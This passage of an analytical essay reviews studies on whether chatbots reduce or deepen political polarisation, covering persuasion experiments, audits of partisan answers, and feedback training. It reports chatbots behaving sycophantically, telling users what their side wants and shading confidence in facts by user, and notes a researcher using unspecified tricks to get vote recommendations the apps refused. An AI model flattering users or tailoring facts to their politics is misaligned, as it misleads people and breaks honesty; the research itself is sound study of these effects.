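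This weighting guarantees much of the result. Suppose opinions run from −10 on the far left to 10 on the far right, with one user at each end, and a chatbot gives both an answer at −2. The left-wing user moves to 0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × −2 = −8.4 and the right-wing user to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × −2 = 7.6, so the gap between them falls from 20 to 16. It would also fall to 16 if the chatbot answered both from the far right, because any answer given to both users removes a fifth of the gap.

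Burn-Murdoch did measure how much the answers vary from user to user. If the chatbot answered the left-wing user from a position of −6 and the right-wing user from 6, the gap would fall only to 18.4. The analysis shows that chatbots gave people with extreme views answers less extreme than those views, but it does not show that anyone would change their mind.

Rosen-Birch made a similar objection. Burn-Murdoch had justified the weighting with a study of chatbots that were trying to persuade people, which is weak evidence about chatbots that answer questions. Nobody has shown, either, that one model's replies to another predict how people respond. These criticisms are sound. Rosen-Birch also accused the column of ignoring sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. That is less fair, because Burn-Murdoch said the result held after allowing for it. But chatbots may flatter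 a real person over months of use more than a simulated one in a single conversation.

### Persuading real people

Aldahoul and colleagues also ran an experiment on voters who were looking for information. Those who discussed political issues with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. People who followed the news closely or knew chatbots well were no less susceptible.

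This supports the claim that chatbots shift opinion even when persuasion is not the aim, but an average shift can leave the parties as far apart as before. Suppose 80 per cent of party A and 20 per cent of party B support a policy that the chatbot opposes, which gives an overlap of 0.4. If support falls by 5 points in both parties, to 75 and 15 per cent, the overlap is still 0.4. If the chatbot instead converts a tenth of the supporters in each party, support falls to 72 and 18 per cent and the overlap rises to 0.46. The parties therefore converge only if the chatbot has more effect on the party that disagrees with it.

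The best evidence that chatbots can pull people towards common views concerns conspiracy theories. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Among participants who discussed their theory with the model, belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99 per cent of a sample of the model's claims to be true.

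The model could respond to each person's evidence, which a pamphlet or a television programme cannot do. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers had chosen what the model would argue. A believer at home can ask a chatbot for evidence for the theory, or end the conversation.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the study Burn-Murdoch had relied on, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well chatbots persuade people on ordinary political issues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 issues. Across the conditions tested, the models moved opinions by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the version tuned hardest for persuasion moved them by about 16. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the techniques that increased persuasion also tended to make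 those claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

Burn-Murdoch's assumed weight of 20 per cent is probably too high for a chatbot that is only answering a question. It would move a user who starts 50 points from the chatbot by 10 points, which is close to Hackenburg's average for models that were trying to persuade.

Models can also change how people feel about candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one side before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing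 voters by around 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

The researchers' instructions determined which way opinion moved, and the owner of a chatbot that millions of people use could give it such instructions. Requiring accuracy may limit this power somewhat. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues found that a model without its usual safeguards could strengthen conspiracy beliefs as much as weaken them, but became much worse at strengthening them when told to use only true information. This limit applies only if the operator chooses to impose it, and it offers little protection in disputes about values, where each side can find true facts that support its case.

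### Talking to a simulated opponent

Chatbots can also play a typical supporter of the other party. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on 3,960 American partisans. In one, participants chose between talking to an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a period. On average, they would accept 9.65 minutes of thinking about death to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.06 minutes to avoid a simulated one.

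In another experiment, 500 people spent ten minutes asking a simulated opponent about environmental policy. Afterwards they guessed the other party's views more accurately and rated its supporters 4.3 points warmer on the 100-point thermometer. This experiment had no control group, so some of the rise might have come from asking people twice. In a further experiment, which did have control groups, Democrats who talked to a simulated Republican rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with 17.0 for those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot and 17.1 for those who played Space Invaders. The 12-point difference is almost six times the effect Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts further down people's feeds for a week.

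The simulated partisans were more extreme than the real ones. On a five-point scale of support for environmentally friendly products, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and the simulated Republican scored 3.1. Democrats' own guesses had been even less accurate, so the chatbot still improved them. But such a chatbot could mislead someone who already had an accurate picture of the other side.

Most of the warmth disappeared within a week. Lira Luttges and colleagues followed 1,104 Democrats over that time, and the effect fell from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The change in behaviour may be more useful if it leads to other contact. In a separate experiment, 67 per cent of those who had talked to a simulated opponent then chose to talk to a real one rather than think about death, compared with 61 per cent of the control group.

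A political opponent who defies expectations may have more effect than a typical one. In Kim, Seckin and colleagues' *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,983 Americans chose an issue they cared about and discussed it with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. In the comparison group, the chatbot claimed to share the person's party and agreed with them. Compared with that group, people whose chatbot agreed with them but claimed to belong to the other party ended with a 5.3-point smaller gap between their ratings of the two parties, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other party. When the chatbot claimed to share their party but disagreed with them, the gap was 3.1 points smaller, mainly because people liked their own party less. Participants' opinions on the issue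 did not change.

After at least four weeks, the effects on hostility were no longer detectable. People also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so they might not seek them out. Kim and colleagues see the chatbot mainly as a research tool, because it lets researchers separate an opponent's party from their opinions, which is hard to do with real people.

| Experiment | Conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect |
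|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Chatbot rebuts a conspiracy theory | Belief down about 20% | Unchanged after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chatbot argues for a political position | About 9 points on average | About 40% of the effect left after one month, where tested |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Simulated Republican explains their views to Democrats | Warmth up 0.46 standard deviations | 0.05 after one week |
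| Kim and colleagues | Simulated opponent agrees with the participant | Hostility down 5.3 points | None detectable after at least four weeks |

In these studies, changes in beliefs lasted longer than changes in feelings. This may be because people rarely hear new arguments for an old conspiracy theory, whereas partisans hear new reasons to dislike the other side every day. If so, people would need to have such conversations regularly for chatbots to reduce hostility.

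### One answer that both sides approve of

If people on opposing political sides are to keep using the same chatbots, both sides must find the answers acceptable. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible on 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They first discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of the remaining answers, they define the neutral one as the answer with the smallest difference in approval between the sides.

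Suppose supporters and opponents of gun control rate four answers from 0 to 1. An argument for gun control scores 0.85 with supporters and 0.45 with opponents, and an argument against it scores the reverse. A refusal to answer scores 0.30 with both, and an answer that presents both arguments scores 0.75 and 0.73. The refusal has the smallest gap between the two sides' ratings, but the definition excludes it because both sides rate the two-sided answer higher. The definition selects the two-sided answer because its gap of 0.02 is the smallest of those left.

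Stray and colleagues took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and generated eight answers to each. Five were the normal responses of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. Of the other three, one argued for one side, one argued for the other, and one gave each side a short paragraph. Each of the 7,434 participants rated four answers without knowing which model had written them.

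On every issue, at least one answer got high approval from both sides, and the two-sided answer was most often the neutral one. On average, the two sides' approval of it differed by less than 5 per cent. It also scored less than 10 per cent below an answer that simply agreed with the participant, so a company would lose little approval by being balanced. The models' normal answers did less well. All except Grok's got higher approval from liberals than from conservatives on average, though the lean varied by issue, and answers to angry questions got lower ratings.

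The result weakens the claim that a politically divided public must want chatbots that take sides, but participants read a single answer to each issue in a paid survey. They did not choose a chatbot to use for months, and over that time a 10 per cent preference for agreement might matter more. They may also have approved of an answer without taking in the other side's paragraph. The issues were deliberately about values, such as whether to tax carbon. On a question of fact, such as whether the climate is warming, an answer that gave each side a paragraph could misinform readers even if both sides liked it.

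### More divided but more polite

ChatGPT seems to have affected opinion on Reddit's largest political forum in nearly the opposite way to what the convergence argument predicts. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, compared millions of comments from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average shift was large enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30 per cent of that side. Yet comments also became less hostile and less toxic.

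Sycophancy could explain both changes. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they were answering. This softened disagreement in replies to the other party and, more strongly, reinforced shared views in replies to the same party. AI-assisted comments were also more measured. Division grew mostly among users who posted less often, whose comments also showed the strongest signs of AI help after ChatGPT's release.

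It is harder to establish that ChatGPT caused the change. Everyone gained access at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up the effects of other events, such as the American midterm elections three weeks earlier. Wang and colleagues ran several tests that make the elections or a trend across Reddit unlikely explanations. The effect was also concentrated among likely AI users, which supports the view that ChatGPT was the cause. The direction of the shift supports it too, because people selected for leaning one way would normally look more moderate when measured again.

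Other features of the study leave more doubt. The researchers had no record of who used AI, so they inferred it from signs such as the length and predictability of comments. They measured political slant by comparing a comment's wording with speeches in Congress. AI tends to write formally, so people who used it to polish their comments might sound more like politicians, and therefore appear more partisan, without having changed their opinions. Much of the shift would also have had to come from a minority of people. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of adults using ChatGPT in 2023 was less than half the 2026 figure of 44 per cent.

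The claim that ChatGPT reduced hostility is the less secure of the two causal claims, because hostility also fell in comments that seemed to be human-written. Wang and colleagues suggest that politer AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the whole forum. That is possible, but the fall could equally have come from changes in moderation or the end of an election campaign. ChatGPT plausibly made some comments more partisan, but the study does not show that the people who posted them had changed their opinions.

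The finding does not contradict the persuasion experiments, because people were using the chatbot for a different purpose. Someone who asks a question may learn something new from the answer, but someone who asks for help with a reply has usually decided what to say. The same model could therefore make people more moderate when they ask it questions and more partisan when they use it to write replies.

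### Whether agreement with experts is neutral

Burn-Murdoch says the chatbots pull people towards "more moderate and expert-aligned stances". Moderate and expert-aligned stances can differ, since experts sometimes hold views that most voters would call extreme. Experts also have more authority on some questions than others. Climate scientists can say how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they have no special knowledge of how much people today should give up for future generations. Someone who moves towards the expert view on carbon taxes has accepted a judgement about values as well as a fact.

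The *Financial Times* analysis used survey questions on both policy preferences and beliefs about society, so it can't show how far chatbots correct mistakes and how far they spread the preferences of highly educated people. Correcting mistakes would give opposing camps more facts in common, but many people would see spreading those preferences as taking sides.

The centre is a political position too. In the 1950s, the leaders of both American parties avoided effective civil rights laws, so a chatbot that nudged everyone towards their middle ground would have nudged people away from supporting equal voting rights. Convergence on prevailing views makes politics calmer but can make people slower to recognise when those views are wrong.

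Many people distrust chatbots on politics. In a June poll of 2,585 people reported in Power 107's *Poll*, 57 per cent of American voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. In Verasight's April 2026 survey, 63 per cent of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide how to vote. The White House also required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI in July 2025, and companies have since used their own tests of neutrality to tune their models.

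Populist movements, which present ordinary people as the victims of a self-serving elite, have a particular reason to object to chatbots that pull people towards expert opinion. Their supporters see a chatbot that agrees with economists, public health officials and judges as repeating the elite's opinions, even if it is accurate on other subjects. They may ignore it or choose a model with different politics. The pull towards expert opinion could then bring most users closer together while leaving a minority further from everyone else. If chatbots all gave similar answers, they would be open to George Wallace's 1968 complaint about the two main American parties, that there wasn't "a dime's worth of difference" between them.

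## 2025–2026: evidence that chatbots differ by user and by party

Most of the evidence that chatbots pull people towards common views comes from experiments in which researchers chose the chatbot and it had no history with the participant. In ordinary life, people choose their own chatbot and may use it for years. Their views could diverge if one chatbot gives different users different answers, or if supporters of each party use different chatbots.

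Personalisation, where a chatbot tailors its answers to what it knows about the user, would be harder to notice. Someone who picks a chatbot for its politics knows that other people have picked a different one, but two neighbours who both use ChatGPT have little reason to suspect that their answers differ.

### ChatGPT's answers to real voters

For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races during the last four days before polls closed in the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension put the same questions to each person's account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models from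 different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

The researchers repeated each question because ChatGPT's answers vary each time. Turning memory on changed the answers by 0.12 standard deviations more than repeating the question with memory off did, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party.

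The effect is small. If the answers Democrats get move 0.10 standard deviations one way and the answers Republicans get move as far the other way, the two sets are 0.20 apart, and two bell curves that far apart overlap by 92%. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed.

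Individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such large changes occur.

The researchers warn that these results are preliminary and may change. The shift towards the user's own party is statistically significant only at the 5 per cent level, and the data covers 160 volunteers and one chatbot over four days. However, the true effect could be larger, because a chatbot can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. If the users in Zu's study are typical, most people give ChatGPT little political information to remember.

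### What chatbots tell scripted users

To test how information about a user changes a chatbot's answers, researchers can write the user's messages themselves. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used different ChatGPT accounts to express opposing views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The account with Republican views got more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", and the one with Democratic views got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". With so few accounts and questions, the study showed only that political views could carry over from one chat to another.

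*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering six systems and 7,500 conversations. Scripted users spent several messages revealing a randomly assigned view, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either.

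| System | Abortion answers that refused to take a position | Range of average positions across user groups, when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate on average |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. The other five usually took no position, but Claude took one in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and only 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Grok gave conservatives answers they would agree with and gave liberals answers nearer the centre. The averages for systems that usually refused depend on few answers, so they are much less certain than GPT's.

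An average across all users can conceal these differences. A chatbot whose answers to liberals score 8 on a political scale and whose answers to conservatives score 2 has the same average as one whose answers to everybody score 5, but only the second gives the two groups anything in common. A centrist average score therefore cannot show whether a chatbot brings people together.

The audits had mixed results on questions of fact. Timoneda found that five of the six systems gave every user firm answers on climate change and the morality of Nazism, while Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. This suggests that a chatbot can adapt to users' values without changing the facts it gives them. But *AI Pandering* (2026) had AI models play users with different politics in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. It found that ChatGPT and Grok expressed different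 levels of confidence in the same facts to different users. The chatbots also recommended different news sources and moved towards the user's original view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, most strongly when that view was extreme.

These effects look far larger than those in the Princeton audit. On abortion, GPT's average answers to different groups were 3.6 points apart, or 36 per cent of the scale, while Princeton's result implies a gap between the parties of about 3 per cent of its scale. The scripts probably explain much of this difference, because Timoneda's users talked almost only about abortion just before asking about it. Timoneda also used the developer interface (API), where models can behave differently than in the ChatGPT app. The Princeton figure is a better guide to what ordinary users saw in 2026, while the scripted audits show how much further a chatbot may adapt to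 someone who constantly talks to it about politics.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

Companies improve their models by training them on people's judgements of which answers are better. People tend to prefer answers they agree with, so models learn to give them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which chatbots endorsed users' beliefs and opinions almost 50 per cent more than other people did, and users trusted the agreeable chatbots more. Companies can limit this sycophancy. According to Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, OpenAI quickly withdrew one ChatGPT update because it was too flattering, and said it would rely less on short-term feedback.

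*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that stating an ideology changed chatbots' answers more than any other biographical detail did, in every model tested. Models may also adapt to people who say nothing about themselves. They usually give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) argues that this is partly because they infer what kind of person would be asking and tailor their answers accordingly. If so, some of the left-wing bias that researchers have measured is sycophancy towards the researchers.

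Users who know about sycophancy can protect themselves only partly. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and the user's satisfaction. Suppose it understates the cost of a tax cut to supporters and overstates it to opponents. A user who knows the size of this distortion can correct for it. But in the model the adviser's answers also depend less on the evidence, so even this user learns less than they would from an honest answer. Users who do not expect any distortion treat it as information, and the two sides end up with different beliefs about the cost.

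### Which chatbot each party chooses

Democrats and Republicans already have somewhat different tastes in chatbots. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on a companion paper, *Political identity drives choice of large language models*, in which 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and later chose one to help them with questions. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude.

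The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid people for accurate answers, so the incentive did not make people ignore politics. Perhaps they thought the chatbot closer to their own views was also more accurate.

People also tended to stay with their choice. About 71 per cent returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. Brand names strengthened this habit but did not account for most of it. The researchers showed the names to some participants and neutral labels to others, and their estimates imply that about 77 per cent of the first group and 65 per cent of the second returned.

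Americans' choice of chatbot split more sharply along political lines when the chatbots' politics were obvious. In an experiment reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 adults chose between two fact-checking chatbots, one listing sources such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones* and the other listing sources such as Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4 per cent of moderates, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The overlap between liberals' and conservatives' choices was therefore 0.47. But participants had no neutral option, which many might have preferred.

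Using different chatbots did not give the two sides different facts. Another 412 people used both chatbots in turn and rated their trust in a set of headlines on a five-point scale. Trust rose by 0.93 points on average when a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline and fell by 0.78 when it correctly rejected a false one. The chatbot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines unwelcome to the user's side, which people were less willing to believe when the other side's chatbot confirmed them.

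This reassuring result depends on both chatbots being accurate. They ran on the same model, had instructions to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and judged between 80 and 91 per cent of headlines correctly. When they were wrong, people still believed them, and trust in true headlines fell by 0.96 points. Partisan chatbots could therefore divide people over facts if their owners cared less about accuracy than He and colleagues did.

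*Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports that people avoid sources from outside their own group even when group membership is irrelevant to the question, and argues that AI can get round this habit. A chatbot with no party label may therefore have an advantage over human sources, but that advantage would shrink if people came to see each chatbot as belonging to a party.

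Most chatbots probably still have mixed audiences. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, and that the difference disappears among people with similar education. If the parties were equal in size and everyone used the same chatbot, frequent users would be about 55 per cent Democratic and 45 per cent Republican. ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, is unlikely to be far from that split. Smaller chatbots such as Grok could more easily have a one-sided audience.

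### How far Grok differs from the rest

Grok and GPT favoured opposite parties when asked to choose candidates in the 2026 US midterms. On 21 October, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of 479 races and told them not to hedge. It asked about each race three times through the developer interface, with web search on. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that GPT chose a major-party candidate 1,111 times, 97.4 per cent of them Democrats, and that Grok did so 1,038 times, 91.7 per cent of them Republicans. The overlap between the two models' party choices was 0.11, where 1 would mean that both chose each party in the same proportions.

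Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT and Grok often chose candidates against a district's partisan lean. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. The models' searches also returned different material, and a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39 per cent of Grok's answers.

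Most voters would not have seen these recommendations, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI said the test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Convovo's director, Tapan Parikh, later used simple tricks to get similar recommendations from the apps. The result also depended on the set-up. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. The test therefore shows which way the models lean when forced to choose, but not how strongly they influence ordinary users.

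A Swedish study used more ordinary requests and found a smaller difference. Before the September 2026 parliamentary election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026) asked six models to write essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts about 107 policy proposals. Another AI model scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to 2 (entirely for it). Grok's average scores had a mean correlation of 0.63 with those of the other five models, whose mean correlation with one another works out at 0.85.

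Grok stood out on particular subjects:

| Proposal | Grok's score | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |

Across all 107 proposals, Grok's scores differed from each other model's by an average of 0.35 points. GPT's differed more, by 0.43 points, because it wrote balanced texts much more often than the rest. Grok was about equally close to the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates, while the other five models were closest to the Social Democrats, though GPT only by a negligible margin. None of these differences in distance from the parties was statistically significant, and Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the AI's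 scores against human judgements.

The type of question also matters. In *invisible coalition partner*, Barmettler (2026) reports that Grok and the French model Mistral voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of Swiss referendum proposals, whether these came from the left or the right. This looks more like a bias towards the status quo than party conservatism. Grok is clearly the most right-leaning of the leading American chatbots on immigration, crime and gender, but calling it "the Republican chatbot" would be too simple.

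Much of this difference probably comes from decisions by Grok's owner. Elon Musk's company presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots it considered too "woke". Timoneda compared two versions and found that Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. An owner can therefore change a chatbot's politics from one version to the next, even if its audience hasn't changed.

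Politicians may be making people more aware of these differences. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, criticises Vice President JD Vance for warning that AI developers will push their politics into its answers, while seeming to exempt Musk. Such warnings could encourage people to choose a chatbot by party even if they would not have noticed a slant themselves.

### How feedback could drive chatbots apart

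Chatbots could also drift apart politically without any owner wanting them to. Törnberg and colleagues describe a "centrifugal alignment spiral", in which people choose chatbots partly by politics and each company trains its chatbot on its own users' feedback. Each chatbot then moves towards its users' politics, which gives people a stronger political reason to choose one over another.

To test the training step, Törnberg and colleagues took two copies of a small model and gave them feedback from different simulated audiences. One audience was 90 per cent Democratic and 10 per cent Republican, and the other had the reverse split. The model produced eight possible answers to each of 500 survey questions. Each simulated Democrat preferred the answer most popular with Democrats in real surveys and rejected the least popular, and each simulated Republican did the same based on Republicans' survey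 responses. Training then made the preferred answers more likely.

The researchers gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties' supporters disagree strongly. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 41 per cent of the questions, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 per cent for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's. If the direction were random, the chance of all five runs with a given model matching the prediction would be 1 in 32.

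The direction of the political difference is better evidence than the percentages, because the researchers did not train two copies on the same audience for comparison and chance may explain some of the different answers. The difference did sometimes spread to new subjects. Copies of Qwen diverged on immigration and culture even though they had received no feedback on either. The other two models did this less consistently.

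Törnberg and colleagues chose the 90/10 split as a stress test to see whether feedback could separate models at all, not to imitate today's audiences. With two equally popular chatbots and two parties of equal size, the choice gaps of 10.3 and 19.9 points would give audiences split about 55/45 and 60/40. The simulation also exaggerated the contrast by having every Democrat follow the majority of Democrats and every Republican follow the majority of Republicans. With gentler training, even the 90/10 audiences produced different answers to only 3 to 4 per cent of questions in the two models tested.

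Mixing the audiences' feedback nearly removed the effect. In a test on an even smaller model, the researchers gradually replaced each copy's own feedback with feedback from the whole population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The researchers ran each of these tests only once. A separate test without pooling that differed only in its random starting point gave 26.9 per cent instead of 31.9, so chance can shift these figures by several points. The fall to 3.8 per cent is far too large for chance to explain. A company whose chatbot has politically mixed users already gets some of this protection if it trains on everyone's feedback together.

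### How much politics must matter for a spiral

The spiral also depends on how much people care about a chatbot's politics. Törnberg and colleagues represent this with a number, α, and place users and chatbots on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a user is choosing between two chatbots, and one is closer to the user's position by a distance of 2d. The probability of choosing the closer one is

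P = 1/(1 + e^(−2αd))

If α is 0, politics makes no difference and P is one half. A higher α makes the closer chatbot more likely. If the parties are mirror images of each other, a share P of one party and 1 − P of the other choose the same chatbot. The gap between them is therefore

g = P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1 = tanh(αd)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that is close to αd when αd is small. Reversing it gives

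α = atanh(g)/d

The gap in the first task was 10.3 points, so g is 0.103. The inverse function is atanh(g) = ½ ln((1 + g)/(1 − g)) = ½ ln(1.103/0.897) ≈ 0.103. If d is 0.10, α is 0.103/0.10 = 1.03.

But nobody measured d, so a given gap could mean that people care a lot about a small difference between chatbots or a little about a large one. Törnberg and colleagues therefore try several values of d, and halving it doubles α.

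They then put these choices into a simulation with 5,000 users and four chatbots. In each round, users choose a chatbot, and each chatbot moves a small part of the way towards its audience's average position and a smaller part of the way back to the centre:

new position = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here z is the chatbot's current position, f is its audience's average feedback, η is how strongly the chatbot responds to that feedback, and λ is how strongly training pulls it back to the centre. The main simulation sets η to 0.05 and λ to 0.01.

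A simpler case shows when differences grow. Suppose there are two chatbots, at z and −z, and all users are at either 0.4 or −0.4, the centres of the two groups in the simulation. The right-hand chatbot's audience has an average position of 0.4 × tanh(αz), or about 0.4αz if z is small. The chatbot moves further right only if 0.05 × (0.4αz − z) is greater than 0.01z, which requires α above 3.

| Gap between the parties' choices | Assumed d | α | Small differences in the simpler case |
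|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 1.03 | Shrink |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 2.07 | Shrink |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 2.02 | Shrink |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 4.03 | Grow |

The main simulation uses an α of 4, near the top of this range, and the chatbots move apart. Their final order mostly follows the small random differences they started with. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the chatbots, so that none learned from its own audience, the spiral largely disappeared. Users' habit of returning to the same chatbot strengthens the spiral and can start it in borderline cases. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that the choices people made in the experiment are compatible with both growing and shrinking differences.

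Researchers have not yet tested one link in the spiral, whether people would notice the particular differences that feedback training creates. The choice experiment does not show this because it used existing commercial systems, which differ in style and quality as well as politics. Researchers could test it by letting people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without labels. Companies also disclose little about how they use feedback, so outsiders do not know whether any commercial chatbot is learning mainly from one party's supporters. The spiral is plausible, but at present an owner's decisions explain Grok's politics better.

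### Separate chatbots or separate answers

Pooling feedback is easy within one company but difficult between rivals, which have commercial reasons to keep their data private and please their existing customers. Pooling also requires someone to decide whose preferences count and how much. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, told Stanford GSB that offering models with different politics could seem less coercive, because no single company would be imposing its values on everyone. But he also asked whether it would be good for people to choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

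A company could avoid that choice by letting one chatbot adapt to each user. Törnberg and colleagues tried this by training models on equal amounts of feedback from both parties and telling them which party each user belonged to. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19 to 24 per cent of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3 to 4 per cent. In the earlier experiment, Qwen's copies had moved furthest apart and Mistral's the least. Each model had only one run, so this is only weak evidence that personalisation might replace differences between chatbots with differences in how a single chatbot answers each party.

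## 2023–2026: national AI systems and the prospect of new blocs

In February 2023 China began blocking ChatGPT, and Chinese companies soon launched their own chatbots. If people in China and the United States rely on models that describe politics differently, people in each country could come to agree among themselves while sharing fewer facts with people in the other.

### What Chinese models leave out

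Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before launching a public chatbot, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed this process, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also checks how chatbots answer sensitive questions, and in a campaign from April to July 2025 it made companies strengthen their political filters.

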